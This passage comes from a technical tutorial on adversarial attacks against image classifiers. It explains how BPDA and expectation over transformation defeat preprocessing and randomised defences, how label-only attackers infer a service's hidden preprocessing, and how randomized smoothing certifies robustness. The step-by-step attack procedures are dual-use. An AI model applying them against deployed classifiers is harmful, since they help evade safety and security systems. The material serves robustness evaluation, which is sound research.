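The backward pass uses the stand-in's slopes, which form the matrix $J_{\tilde g}$:

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_{\tilde g}(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_v L(f(v), y)\,\Big|_{v = g(x)}$$

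Because $g(x)$ is usually close to $x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity, $\tilde g(x) = x$. Its derivative is the identity matrix, so the attack changes the original picture using the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed one. In most software, this takes one line of code, which replaces $g(x)$ with $\tilde g(x) + \text{detach}\big(g(x) - \tilde g(x)\big)$. This expression equals $g(x)$ but has the gradient of $\tilde g(x)$.

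### One pixel through eight levels

Suppose a classifier's margin loss depends on a single pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1:

$$L(v) = 10v - 4.8$$

The classifier is wrong when the loss is positive. The pixel starts at 120/255, the perturbation budget is 8/255, and each PGD step moves the pixel by 2/255. The defence rounds the pixel to the nearest of eight levels, which are about 36/255 apart.

| Pixel submitted | Loss without rounding | Pixel after rounding | Loss with rounding | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
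|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −0.09 | 109.3 | −0.51 | 0 | 10 |
| 122 | −0.02 | 109.3 | −0.51 | 0 | 10 |
| 124 | 0.06 | 109.3 | −0.51 | 0 | 10 |
| 126 | 0.14 | 109.3 | −0.51 | 0 | 10 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 145.7 | 0.91 | 0 | 10 |

An attack on the bare classifier stops when it succeeds at a pixel value of 124, but rounding undoes the change. PGD on the whole pipeline never moves the pixel from 120, because the rounding function is flat there and the chain rule multiplies the classifier's slope of 10 by 0. BPDA multiplies the slope by 1 instead, so the pixel keeps moving even though the loss doesn't change for three steps. At 128, the pixel rounds to the next level and the pipeline makes a mistake.

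The identity is a reasonable stand-in for rounding because the rounding function rises from 0 to 1 as its input does, so its average slope is 1 even though it is flat between jumps. Rounding concentrates a perturbation in fewer pixels without making it smaller on average. If pixel values are spread evenly, raising them all by 8/255 moves only 22% of them to the next level, but each of those rises by 36/255, so the average change is still 8/255.

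A simpler attack uses the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes. If the stand-in is the identity, this means attacking the classifier without the preprocessing step, and in the example that attack stops at 124. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective than BPDA against another.

### Choosing the stand-in

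Any stand-in for rounding that rises with the pixel value multiplies that pixel's gradient by a positive number. $\ell_\infty$ PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes the same steps as with the identity, unless the slope is so small that it rounds to zero. An $\ell_2$ attack also uses the gradient's size, so a curve that is steeper near the midpoints between levels may help by directing the budget to pixels that can reach the next level.

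The identity won't work when the output has a different form from the input. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns each pixel value into a row of $l$ bits and sets bit $k$ to 1 if the value is above $k/l$. With ten bits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in for each bit:

$$\tilde g(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

This value has to be rounded up to give the real encoding, not down as their paper says, because it is below 1 for every bit.

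The defence looked strong because its developers tested it with their own attack, which searched over the encoded bits and was weaker than BPDA. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, a model without adversarial training had 50% accuracy under the developers' attack and 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under the developers' attack and 30% under BPDA. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding gave 47% accuracy, so the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training, which used the weaker attack to generate its examples.

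Researchers have written differentiable versions of JPEG that replace the rounding with a smooth curve. If a step is too complicated for that, a tester can train a neural network to imitate it and backpropagate through the network. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mentions this approach for input transformations. This can fail because training rewards the network for matching the step's outputs, while the attack needs useful gradients. A network that reproduced the eight-level staircase perfectly would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

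A tester can check a stand-in by moving some pictures along the BPDA gradient by the full budget and measuring the loss through the real pipeline. The loss should usually rise, though the size of the rise can differ greatly from the gradient's prediction. In the one-pixel example, the predicted rise is 0.31 and the real rise is 1.43. If the loss is as likely to fall as to rise, the attack is following noise, and a high robust accuracy is not evidence that the defence works.

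### The transformations of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, 3-bit colour, JPEG at quality 75, total-variation smoothing, and quilting. Quilting rebuilds the picture from a database of a million 5-by-5 patches of clean pictures. They also retrained the classifier on transformed pictures. The attacker in their hardest test had the retrained classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation.

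The table shows accuracy for the three strongest transformations and for a model that Tramèr and colleagues trained on adversarial examples made with other networks. The perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm was 6% of the image's.

| Defence | Clean | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 41.06% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 48.41% |
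| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 30.51% |
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 22.23% |

The comparison favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained model but only half of each of the other systems. In the smoothing row, ten gradient steps did less damage than one, which shouldn't happen if the attack is working properly.

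Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and impossible to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the transformation. They used BPDA with the identity function as the approximation for reduced colour depth and JPEG, averaged gradients over random draws for cropping, and combined the two methods for smoothing and quilting. The attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class on every picture.

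They did this at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, 1% of the picture's length, where the best defences had kept over 60% accuracy. The paper gives the corresponding root-mean-square change per pixel as 0.05 in its text and 0.005 in its table. Only 0.005 fits, since pixel values in a typical photograph have a root mean square of around 0.5. It is little more than one step out of 255. Quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works, according to a footnote that cites its developers.

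Researchers kept proposing similar defences. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) combines retraining with a version of JPEG whose rounding table was tuned by an algorithm to remove perturbations. Researchers also kept breaking published defences with attacks built for each one, notably in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) describes preprocessing defences as "largely ineffective" against an attacker with full access.

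### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi use preprocessing to detect adversarial examples. Their system classifies each picture as submitted and again after each "squeezer" reduces its colour depth or smooths it. For each squeezer, the system adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives a score between 0 and 2. It rejects the picture if any score exceeds a threshold.

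Against attacks not designed to evade it, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits), 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It wrongly rejected 4% to 8% of clean pictures. The detection rates are averages across attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of examples from the one-step gradient attack and 55% from the basic iterative method.

An attacker who knows about the detector needs a picture that fools the classifier in the same way before and after squeezing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) adds the detector's score to the Carlini–Wagner objective as a penalty and reports 100% success on MNIST. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) defeats the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with stronger settings of existing attacks, and reports little visible distortion in the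 pictures.

Xu, Evans and Qi reran the attack by He and colleagues on their own MNIST model, with a much stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The attack succeeded on 68% of pictures. When they capped the change at 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1%.

That 1% is weak evidence of robustness. The attack has no gradient for the rounding step and relies on random restarts to get past it. It also minimises the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation, and the largest pixel change in its successful pictures averaged 0.79. Xu, Evans and Qi seem to have clipped these perturbations to 0.3 instead of searching within that limit. A better test would run PGD within the limit and use BPDA for the rounding.

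Even so, rounding may give real protection on MNIST. The one-bit squeezer used there turns every pixel black or white, and nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other. A change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. The zero gradient is therefore correct for most of the picture, and the attacker can use only the grey pixels, mainly at the edges of the strokes. Photographs have pixels at every brightness, so success on MNIST is a poor guide to how well colour-depth reduction will protect them.

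### When the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing

Deployed classifiers nearly always resize, crop or compress their inputs, whether or not this is meant as a defence. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much this hinders an attacker who sees only labels. Such an attacker compares the labels of many slightly different pictures. If preprocessing makes two of them identical, the attacker learns nothing from the second query.

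They attacked an ImageNet ResNet-18 with HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, and compared its plain form with versions that use knowledge of the preprocessing. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbations found, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Preprocessing | Plain attack | Attack that knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
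| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Sitawarin and colleagues describe the worst case as a sevenfold loss of effectiveness. Part of that loss comes from picture size. A picture with 1,024 pixels on each side has 21 times as many pixels as one with 224, so the same change to every pixel makes the $\ell_2$ length 4.6 times as large. Measured per pixel, the plain attack's perturbation grew by only about 50%. The right-hand column is still much lower than the middle one, and that comparison doesn't depend on picture size.

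For cropping and resizing, the stronger attack shrinks the picture first and attacks at the classifier's own resolution. It then looks for the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the same small one. Resizing is a linear operation, a matrix $M$, so this has an exact solution:

$$x' = x + M^{+}\big(x'_{\text{small}} - x_{\text{small}}\big)$$

Here $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest change with the required effect. If the resizing keeps one pixel of each pair, the attack changes only that pixel. If it averages the pair, the shortest way to raise the average by 0.1 is to raise both pixels by 0.1. This is why bilinear resizing needs a longer perturbation.

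Rounding and JPEG have no such shortcut, so the attack applies the preprocessing to its own test pictures before sending them. This way, it explores only directions that the preprocessing preserves. It then backpropagates the estimated gradient to the original picture through a differentiable approximation of the step, much as BPDA does.

With JPEG, this attack needed a perturbation less than half as long as on the bare classifier, so compression made the system easier to fool. One likely reason is rounding, which can turn a small push across a midpoint into a much larger change, as in the one-pixel example. Compression by a neural network was the most robust, but the attack suits it less well because compressing a picture twice gives a different result from compressing it once. A white-box test with BPDA would show how much of that robustness is real.

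More queries don't make up for ignoring the preprocessing. In the two cases Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored preprocessing never caught up with the one that accounted for it. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, also built a label-only attack that accounts for resizing, and found that it defeats most defences designed to make resizing safe.

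The attacker can also find out what the preprocessing is. Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two pictures that differ by only 1/255 in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change is likely to alter one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and changes both pictures in a way that this step would erase. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

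In tests on models hosted by Hugging Face, with ten sampled for each experiment, identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, a JPEG quality setting 70, and a common resizing method 49. Searching through every size from 200 to 800 pixels took 632. The attacker has to identify the step only once and can then attack any number of pictures. The method works only if the real step is among the guesses, so an unusual secret step would be harder to identify. Knowing the steps also helps less when several are chained. With resizing, cropping and JPEG together, it shortened the perturbation by a little under half in a targeted attack.

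*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a secret preprocessing step outside image classification. Magika, Google's tool for identifying file types, reads only certain stretches of bytes from each file. The defender changed where those stretches begin, and the attacker built adversarial files using the public version, without knowing the new positions. Far fewer of the attacks transferred, but nearly all succeeded once the attacker made larger changes than those used in training. An attacker who could query the service might be able to locate the stretches first by changing bytes in different places and checking whether the label changes.

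## Counting success when the defence answers at random

A defence with a fixed preprocessing step always gives the same picture the same label, so an attack on that picture either succeeds or fails. A defence that draws new random numbers for every query may label the same picture "cat" once and "dog" the next time. The tester needs a rule for turning several answers into one result, and should choose it before attacking, because the choice can change measured robustness by tens of percentage points.

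### Scoring the same answers in four ways

Suppose an attack on a two-class defence has produced three adversarial pictures. On each query, the defence mislabels picture A with probability 0%, B with 10% and C with 60%. The table shows the chance that each picture counts as correctly classified.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 100% | 90% | 40% | 77% |
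| Average over many draws | 100% | 90% | 40% | 77% |
| Majority vote of 101 draws | 100% | practically 100% | 2% | 67% |
| Correct on all of 20 attempts | 100% | 12% | practically 0 | 37% |

Accuracy measured on one random draw estimates the same quantity as the average over several draws, but the average is less noisy. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports the mean of ten runs with a 95% interval, such as 88.10% ± 0.16 for clean accuracy. A narrow interval shows that the draws add little uncertainty, but a stronger attack could still give a much lower robust accuracy.

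Scoring a defence by majority vote changes the system being tested as well as the score, so it is fair only if the deployed service also uses a majority vote over the same number of draws. Voting protects picture B but makes the error on picture C almost certain.

Some services combine draws by averaging probabilities instead of counting votes. If $p_c(t(x;\theta_i))$ is the probability of class $c$ after the $i$-th random transformation, the two rules are

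$$\hat y_{\text{average}} = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n p_c(t(x;\theta_i)), \qquad \hat y_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{c \text{ wins draw } i\}$$

Suppose three draws give "cat" probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10%, and "dog" the rest. "Cat" wins the vote two to one, but its average is 40%, so averaging gives "dog". Sitawarin and colleagues found that averaging worked better than voting for their defence. Averaging also depends on the logit scale, because a very large scale pushes every probability close to 0 or 1, which makes the average nearly equal to the share of votes.

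Counting an attack as successful if the defence fails on any of $n$ attempts models an attacker who needs to succeed only once. This rule can be combined with the others, for example by allowing 20 attempts against a service that takes 100 votes on each attempt.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

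$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $q = 10\%$, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Seven attempts are enough for a better than even chance. With $q$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

Repeated attempts with the same input are independent only if the defence draws fresh random numbers each time. If it uses the same seed every time or returns a stored answer, every attempt gives the same result. If it rotates through three seeds, the attacker can get at most three different results.

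The formula also applies only to a single picture. Suppose a defence always mislabels a tenth of the pictures and never mislabels the rest. Its accuracy is 90% on one draw and still 90% after 20 attempts, but applying the formula to the average $q$ would give 12%. A tester therefore has to repeat the queries for each picture, or estimate $q$ for each picture and average the values of $(1-q)^n$.

### Persistent attackers

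An attacker can send the same input to a randomised defence repeatedly until one attempt succeeds, and needs to see only the label. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this advantage the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

They measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier that votes over copies of a picture with random noise added. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each ordinary test picture, split the answers into groups of $n$, and counted each group's most common label as one prediction. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that uses the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the deterministic one at every $n$ they tried, including the usual 100 votes.

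The argument that randomness always hurts against such an attacker holds on average, but not for every picture. Picture B has a 10% chance of being misclassified on every attempt if the seed is fixed, and an 88% chance of being misclassified at least once in 20 attempts if the defence draws afresh each time. The fixed seed is much safer overall, but the attacker can keep using any picture on which it fails.

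A defender has several possible replies:

- **Limit the queries.** Three attempts on picture B succeed 27% of the time instead of 88%. The tester should set $n$ to the limit that the service enforces, and allow for attackers with several accounts.
- **Fix the seed.** If the service computes the seed from the file, sending the same file again achieves nothing, but changing one pixel by 1/255 produces a new seed and a fresh attempt. Using one seed for all inputs closes that gap. It also removes the variation that hinders query attacks, and an attacker who learns the seed can optimise against the exact noise.
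- **Detect repeats.** Exact copies are easy to catch, but the attacker can make tiny changes to each copy, so the service has to recognise near-duplicates. Twenty queries are also far fewer than the thousands a label-only attack sends, so a detector tuned to those attacks may miss them.
- **Vote over more draws.** A majority of five reduces the chance of an error on picture B from 10% to 0.86%, and to 16% over 20 attempts. It takes five times the computation and doesn't help with picture C.

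Of these, Lucas and colleagues tested the fixed seed, using one for all inputs, and varied the number of votes.

### Why randomness makes testing harder

Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. Testers can't quickly check whether the loss changes smoothly with the input, and the query attacks they use to expose gradient masking become weaker. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) also cite claims that label-only attacks perform poorly on random models. To handle the randomness, testers usually have to build an attack for the particular defence, for instance one that averages gradients.

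Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend testing a deterministic version alongside the random one, as they did for three defences. When a defence voted over five or more noisy copies, PGD left both versions with about the same accuracy. The two versions of a defence based on an energy model were nearly identical.

The results for DiffPure, which cleans its input with a diffusion model, are less clear. Robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed seed, 83% with two alternating seeds and 88% with the original random draws. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning. But the 21-point gap between the fixed seed and the original draws is large. Some of it may be real robustness, because a perturbation has to work against varied noise, and some may arise because the attack fails to follow a gradient that changes from step to step.

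A deterministic version of the defence also allows a brute-force check. The tester picks one to six directions in image space, tries every point on a grid within the perturbation budget, and runs PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid search finds mistakes that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence already known to mask gradients. The grid search found 95% of the pictures that any of their methods could break, while one run of PGD found 63% and 20 restarts found 91%. On an undefended model, one run found 92% and 20 restarts found them all.

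### A vote with a proof

Voting can give a guarantee if the randomness has the right form. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel value with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $g$ returns the class that $f$ would choose most often over infinitely many noisy copies. Let $c_A$ be that class. Suppose its probability is at least $a$ and every other class's probability is at most $b$, with $a \geq b$. The theorem states that $g(x+\delta) = c_A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ whose $\ell_2$ length is below

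$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b)}{2}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 2.326 and 1% becomes −2.326. With noise of 0.5, a top class at 99% and every other class at no more than 1%, the certified radius is

$$R = 0.5 \cdot \frac{2.326 + 2.326}{2} \approx 1.16$$

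At 90% instead of 99%, it would be 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with those probabilities. Perturbing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shift costs $c_A$ the most votes if the classifier's boundary is flat and lies at right angles to it. Even then, $c_A$ keeps a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(a) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

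In the example, this share is 91% after a perturbation of length 0.5, 63% after one of length 1, and 50% after one of length 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the certification procedure estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then classifies 100,000 new ones and computes a lower bound on that class's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the classifier labels 99,000 of these copies "cat", the radius falls only from 1.163 to about 1.145. With 99 out of only 100 copies labelled "cat", the bound would be about 91% and the radius 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times the noise level.

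### What the certificate covers and costs

The certificate means that the answer won't change within the radius, but the answer may still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only pictures that are both correctly classified and certified at the stated radius. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on robustness, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

The guarantee also covers only $\ell_2$ perturbations directly. A radius of 1.16 allows a change of about 5/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture, but less than 1/255 in a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, which has 49 times as many values. It does not cover the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 in either case.

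A real service can take votes from only a limited number of noisy copies of each picture, so it abstains when no class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with noise of 0.25, abstentions fell from 12% of pictures with 100 copies to 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by bringing the vote close to a tie, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether an abstention counts as a failure.

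The procedure may also return a class other than $g$'s with a probability of up to 0.1%. If errors occurred at that maximum rate, a thousand independent attempts would produce at least one error 63% of the time. Fixing the seed does not solve this. Lucas and colleagues point out that the certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise, because the copies are then not a valid random sample.

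Larger radii need more noise, which hides the picture's content. In the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. To handle noisy pictures, the classifier usually needs training on them or a separate denoiser.

Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics card of the time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Answering without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies.

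### Why random resizing has no such proof

Adding Gaussian noise to the original picture or a perturbed one can produce the same noisy copies, with slightly different probabilities. The theorem works because the size of that difference can be calculated.

Random resizing doesn't have this property. Suppose a defence picks one of 100 ways to resize and pad its input. The 100 versions of the original picture and the 100 versions of the perturbed one may have no picture in common. A classifier could label all the first set "cat" and all the second "dog", so even a unanimous vote on the original doesn't guarantee the same label for nearby pictures. Random JPEG compression has the same problem whenever rounding doesn't remove the perturbation.

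A defender can still use resizing, compression or denoising in a certified system by adding the Gaussian noise first. The theorem allows $f$ to be any function, even a random one, so $f$ can include these steps. The robustness guarantee then comes entirely from the noise and the vote.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent progress comes from better denoising. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that a diffusion model can clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that the cleaned pictures still differ from real ones in ways that mislead the classifier. They fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen to make those differences as harmful as possible. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

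| $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned classifier | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The gain since 2019 is large, though the newer systems also use much bigger networks. The gain over earlier diffusion denoising is less certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 pictures, which gives the 74% a margin of error of about nine points either way.

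The method certified 54.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0, compared with previous best results of 51.9% and 42.8%. At a radius of 0.25 it certified 69.6%, less than the 74.9% certified by SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that uses adversarial training.

One noise level cannot suit every picture, since a low one limits the radius and a high one makes difficult pictures unrecognisable. But the theorem assumes that the noise level stays the same when the attacker perturbs the picture, so a defender can't just choose the best level for each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the level and certify that the choice won't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total error probability is the sum of the two models' error probabilities. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6%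 to 20.0% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, but each answer took about 60% more computation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling and voting by building a network whose outputs provably cannot change by more than its input does. The gap between the scores therefore gives the radius directly, and the guarantee is certain instead of 99.9% likely. They scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters and report up to 8% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 than earlier networks of this kind.

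Some of the highest recent certified accuracies do not come from valid certificates. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 75.2% at radius 1 and 85.4% at radius 0 for a network trained without noise. When they ran standard certification, which uses real noisy copies of the input, on a network trained the same way, they got 0% and 8.4%.

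The method replaces the noisy copies with samples from a simplified model of how the network behaves near the clean picture. The confidence bound covers the sampling error within that model but not the difference between the model and the network, so the theorem doesn't apply. A tester who doubts a certificate can run PGD within the claimed radius. Finding adversarial examples there more often than the stated error rate allows would disprove the certificate.

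## Averaging gradients over random transformations

Most defences that transform the input at random have no certificate of robustness, so a tester has to measure their robustness by attacking them. Ordinary PGD is a poor attack for this purpose because it computes each gradient for one random transformation, and the defence then classifies the image using another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random transformations to find one perturbation that works on most of them.

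### The expected loss and its gradient

For each query, the defence draws random settings $\theta$, such as a size and a position, and classifies the transformed picture $t(x;\theta)$. Within the usual perturbation budget, EOT looks for the picture $x'$ with the highest average loss:

$$\max_{x'} H(x'), \qquad H(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(t(x';\theta)),\, y)\big]$$

The attack can estimate the gradient by sampling, because the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

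$$\nabla H(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f(t(x';\theta)),\, y)\big]$$

With a finite number of possible draws and fixed probabilities, $H$ is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. With continuous settings, such as an angle of rotation, the average is an integral. Moving the derivative inside it is safe under three conditions:

- The probabilities of the draws don't depend on the picture.
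- For almost every draw, the loss is differentiable at $x'$.
- Near $x'$, each draw's loss has no jumps, and its slope stays below a limit whose average over the draws is finite.

Athalye and colleagues use the equality without stating conditions. It normally holds when rotation, smooth resizing or added noise is applied to the input of an ordinary network.

A defence breaks the first condition if the picture influences what it draws. Suppose it darkens the picture with probability $v$, the value of one pixel, and the loss is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average loss is $v$, with a slope of 1, but the loss for each draw is a constant with a slope of 0. The missing part comes from the changing probabilities, and the full gradient is

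$$\nabla H(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_{x'} L + L\,\nabla_{x'} \log p(\theta \mid x')\big]$$

Rounding breaks the third condition. Suppose a defence adds random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to a value $v$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The average result is exactly $v$, so its slope is 1. But each draw has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so averaging the slopes gives 0 however many draws are used. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) recommends non-differentiable preprocessing against EOT for this reason. This stops plain EOT, but a tester can compute each draw's gradient with BPDA and average the results. Here, using the identity as the stand-in for rounding gives the correct slope of 1 for every draw.

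### The attack step by step

1. Write a function that draws $\theta$ from the same distribution as the deployed defence.
2. Start from a random point within the budget.
3. Draw $n$ new settings and apply each transformation to the current picture.
4. For each draw, backpropagate the loss through the classifier and the transformation to the untransformed picture.
5. Average the $n$ gradients, step in the direction of the average's sign, and clip to the budget.
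6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times. Don't stop at the first mistake, which may be a lucky draw.
7. Score the final picture on new draws.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to this update:

$$x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x'_k + \eta\cdot\text{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'} L(f(t(x'_k;\theta_i)),\,y)\Big)\Big)$$

*Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, includes a version of gradient averaging for any random model. It credits the method to Zimmermann, who called it "averaged PGD", or APGD, in 2019. Auto-PGD, which does no averaging, is also abbreviated APGD, so "tested with APGD" can refer to either attack.

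Backpropagating through the transformation matters when the transformation moves pixels. If the defence shifts the image three pixels to the right, the attack has to shift the gradient three pixels back to the left before adding it to the others.

### The stop signs and the turtle

Expectation over transformation (EOT) came out of a dispute about whether adversarial examples are a threat in the physical world. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that they fail when the camera moves. They perturbed pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the object detector YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those perturbed by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the perturbation made little difference.

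YOLO also missed most of the clean signs at that distance, so the attack couldn't lower the detection rate by much. Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack. When the researchers made the perturbations with a separate traffic-sign classifier, a one-step attack lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance, and asked whether anyone could make one that works at most distances.

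OpenAI answered with the cat picture that stayed adversarial under random zooms. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the method produced a picture that survived those too. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the full account, extends the method to solid objects. The attacker changes the object's surface colours, and each random draw sets the camera position, background and lighting. For a given pose, every pixel of the rendered view is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to those colours is easy to compute.

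The researchers attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. For the printed objects, the random transformations also included camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

| Test | Objects or pictures | Views of each | Classified as the target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pictures, simulated views | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| Solid objects, rendered | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
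| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

The random transformations applied to the flat pictures imitated printing and photographing, with rotations of up to 22.5° and zooms from 0.9 to 1.4, but the pictures were never printed. Only the turtle and the baseball were made as physical objects, and the classifier recognised unperturbed 3D prints of both every time.

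These results are strong evidence that changing the viewpoint doesn't defeat adversarial examples in general, although the attack targeted a classifier, not a detector in a moving car. They are weaker evidence about defences tested at a budget of 8/255. The attack penalised large perturbations instead of capping them, and by the paper's measure of colour distance, the solid objects needed perturbations about 100 times as large per pixel as the flat pictures. An attack generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of transformations.

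### Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

The formula for $H$ averages losses. The attack can also average the probabilities or the logits over the draws first, and compute one loss from the result:

$$H_{\text{prob}} = L_{\text{CE}}\ \text{of}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p(\theta_i), \qquad H_{\text{logit}} = L\ \text{of}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z(\theta_i)$$

The choice determines how much each draw contributes to the gradient. Suppose a two-class defence gives a cat picture these scores in three draws. The last three columns show each draw's share of the weight.

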